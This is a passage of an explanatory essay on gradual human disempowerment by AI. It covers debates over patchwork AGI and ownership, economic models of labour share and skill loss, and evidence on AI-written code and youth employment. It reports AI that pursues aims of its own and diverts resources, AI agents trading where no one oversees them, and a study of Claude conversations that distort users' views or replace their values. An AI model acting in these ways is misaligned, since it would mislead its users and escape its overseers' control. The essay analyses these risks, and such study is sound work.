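The exchange assumes that each machine has an owner who could in principle align it. Most safety research makes the related assumption that artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work, will be one system built by one developer. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind suggest that AGI may instead first appear as a "patchwork" of lesser agents with different skills, which pass work to one another.

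One agent might find financial data, a second analyse it and a third write the report, although none could do the whole job alone. A developer could test each agent, find nothing dangerous and miss what the agents can do together. AI would then itself be a distributed system, with no single developer in charge and no single way to shut it down.

As a remedy, they propose designing the market in which the agents deal with one another. It would be partly separate from the human economy, with recorded transactions, reputations that agents can lose, and human oversight. This resembles how governments regulate stock exchanges and has a similar weakness, because agents and their owners may prefer to trade where nobody is watching.

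### Everyone, or everyone but a few?

In his critique *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson (2025) accepts that people may no longer earn wages but points out that somebody will own the machines. If the machines earn nothing, all income goes to their human owners. If they do earn wages, companies can easily make more of them, so competition may push those wages down to the cost of running the machines. Governments could also tax the machines heavily. Davidson therefore expects wealth and power to concentrate in the hands of a few people. He thinks all of humanity would probably lose power only if AI were misaligned. He considers the other ways this could happen about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

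Kulveit replied that ownership is only as secure as the state that enforces it. The British tax authority still collects money in the king's name, but the king has almost no say in how the government spends it. People might likewise own machines on paper without controlling them. One reader objected that British kings lost their power by force. Parliament's supporters beheaded one and drove out another, which looks more like a violent AI takeover than a gradual loss of control.

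Another defender of the paper noted that someone who loses his savings can recover if he is able to work, but a pensioner who loses her pension may starve. He added that most Americans could not legally invest in OpenAI or Anthropic at the time. Davidson answered that such restrictions would apply to AIs too, so they would mainly help wealthy people with access to the best investments. That supports his prediction about who would end up with the power, but it would do little to help everyone else.

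Davidson also finds it hard to see how presidents and chief executives could lose control if they had honest AI advisers. Only a few dozen people would need to agree on a solution, and all of them would want to keep their power. Kulveit thinks this misunderstands how leaders behave. A chief executive or prime minister often serves the institution more than she directs it, and the institution's AI would probably serve it too. A government's AI would be loyal to the government, and its leaders might do little more than approve its decisions.

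A defender of the paper offered a simple model in which two teams of people and AIs compete and only the more powerful one survives. The people in one team ask their AI for as much power as possible, while those in the other add the condition that people stay in charge. The defender expected the first team to win and its people to lose control. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, asked why only one team could survive. He argued that an aligned AI can compete just as hard and still let people decide how to use what it wins. He added that keeping people alive would be cheap, estimating the cost of feeding everyone at about 1% of the world economy. Another participant replied that a company with no human employees could undercut one that still paid people long before such costs became negligible.

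Davidson tried to make the most convincing case for the paper and found it more persuasive than he had expected. In his scenario, about 20 leading companies, and many smaller ones, sell AI that is not trying to seize power but has some worthless aims of its own. People who use it get ahead of their neighbours, even though it diverts an increasing share of resources to those aims. They adopt beliefs that justify this, such as the belief that machines deserve to inherit the Earth, and they avoid AI that tells them otherwise. Davidson thought this story was coherent but such a large change was still unlikely, because millions of AI researchers could meanwhile be working on alignment and people would have years to notice the problem.

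That extra time is one of the best objections to treating gradual disempowerment as an existential risk. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), people are permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and have no realistic way to get it back. They could be numerous and prosperous and still meet this definition. But a slow decline does not meet the definition as long as voters can reverse it, so anyone who calls gradual disempowerment an existential risk also has to explain what would make it permanent.

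Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks the scenarios leave out most of what societies do when something threatens them. He finds that Kulveit and colleagues' work and Kasirzadeh's account of accumulating harms both include only feedback that makes matters worse, so society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. He expects protest, political conflict and different choices in different countries, any of which might slow the process or reverse it. People also respond to what they believe is coming, just as a rumour can ruin a healthy bank, so fear of AI might disrupt a society before AI does.

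The American votes against data centres in November 2026 fit his prediction, but they do not show that resistance will succeed. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, resistance works best while governments and companies still need workers and soldiers, and it may be too late once AI has replaced most of them.

### Models and measurements

Gradual disempowerment is still hard to measure. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) finds that even in military AI, the concept lacks a formal framework to define it. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy, how many major company decisions AI makes, and how hard laws have become for people to understand.

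One attempt at a formula comes from *Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment* (2025). It measures human economic power as the share of all labour income that goes to people:

*P* = *w*ₕ*L*ₕ / (*w*ₕ*L*ₕ + *w*ₐ*L*ₐ)

Here *L*ₕ and *L*ₐ are the amounts of work that people and AI do, and *w*ₕ and *w*ₐ are their wages. The model assumes that human wages fall exponentially as AI does more of the work.

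The formula can give a misleading answer when AI is cheap. Suppose that people do 10% of the work at a wage of 0.5, and AI does the other 90% at a wage of 0.01. People receive 0.05 of the 0.059 paid in total, so their economic power under the formula is 85%, although they have lost nine-tenths of the work. The formula also leaves out income from owning machines, which is the whole basis of Davidson's objection.

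AI may also replace people suddenly rather than gradually. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) models firms that can employ people, machines or both. Under some conditions, firms use a mixture, and their human share falls smoothly as AI improves. Under others, the economy has already split into firms with only people and firms with only machines. A small improvement in AI can then make the machine firms cheaper and drive all the human firms out of business at once, with little warning in employment figures beforehand.

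People could also lose the skills they would need to take control back. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) models this by assuming that people need some skill to learn more, learn by practising, and forget what they do not use. Someone who stops practising may therefore find it very hard to start learning again. In the model, people stay independent until AI reaches a capability of about 0.85, then quickly become dependent on it. Requiring them to do a fifth of their tasks without AI preserves most of their skill.

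The exact threshold depends on the model's assumptions, but there is some evidence that people can lose skills this way. *The enrichment paradox* cites research on doctors who had used AI for about three months to help find growths called adenomas during colonoscopies. When they worked without it, the share of examinations in which they found an adenoma was 21% lower than before they started using AI. This was not a randomised experiment, so differences in patients or workload could explain part of the fall.

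*Who's in Charge?* (2026) looked for a more personal kind of disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, counting cases in which the AI might distort someone's view of reality, replace their values with its own or lead them to act against their values. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but they became more common over time, and users tended to rate such conversations highly. According to the study, teams of people and AIs may outcompete people working alone even if the AI has changed what the people in them want, so human values could lose influence while people still hold the jobs.

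### The work AI has already taken over

Software gives the clearest evidence of AI replacing human work. In October 2024, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed. A year later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Claude wrote about 90% of the code for most teams at the company. AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies.

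This shows that AI can take over a task without taking over the job. Amodei said that Anthropic still needed as many engineers, because they could concentrate on the hardest code and supervise the AI. Disempowerment depends on whether they understand what they approve. An engineer who reads every change still has a lot of influence, but one who approves thousands of changes a day is more like Critch's board, which stopped checking because checking was slow.

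Outside software, it is harder to tell how much work AI has taken over, because employers may hire fewer people for other reasons. The Federal Reserve raised interest rates from near zero to more than 5% between March 2022 and July 2023, which made it more expensive for companies to expand, and many technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic. Any estimate of the jobs lost to AI depends on a guess about how many jobs would exist without it.

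In August 2025, Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues came closer to separating AI from these other causes. Using payroll records, they found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed jobs, after allowing for changes that affected whole companies. Older workers in the same jobs saw no similar fall. If companies keep hiring fewer beginners, they may later lack experienced people who can check what the AI does.

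Even accurate employment figures would be an imperfect measure of how much influence people have. A company could keep all its staff but leave its decisions to AI, or it could replace half its staff while its managers and shareholders kept full control.
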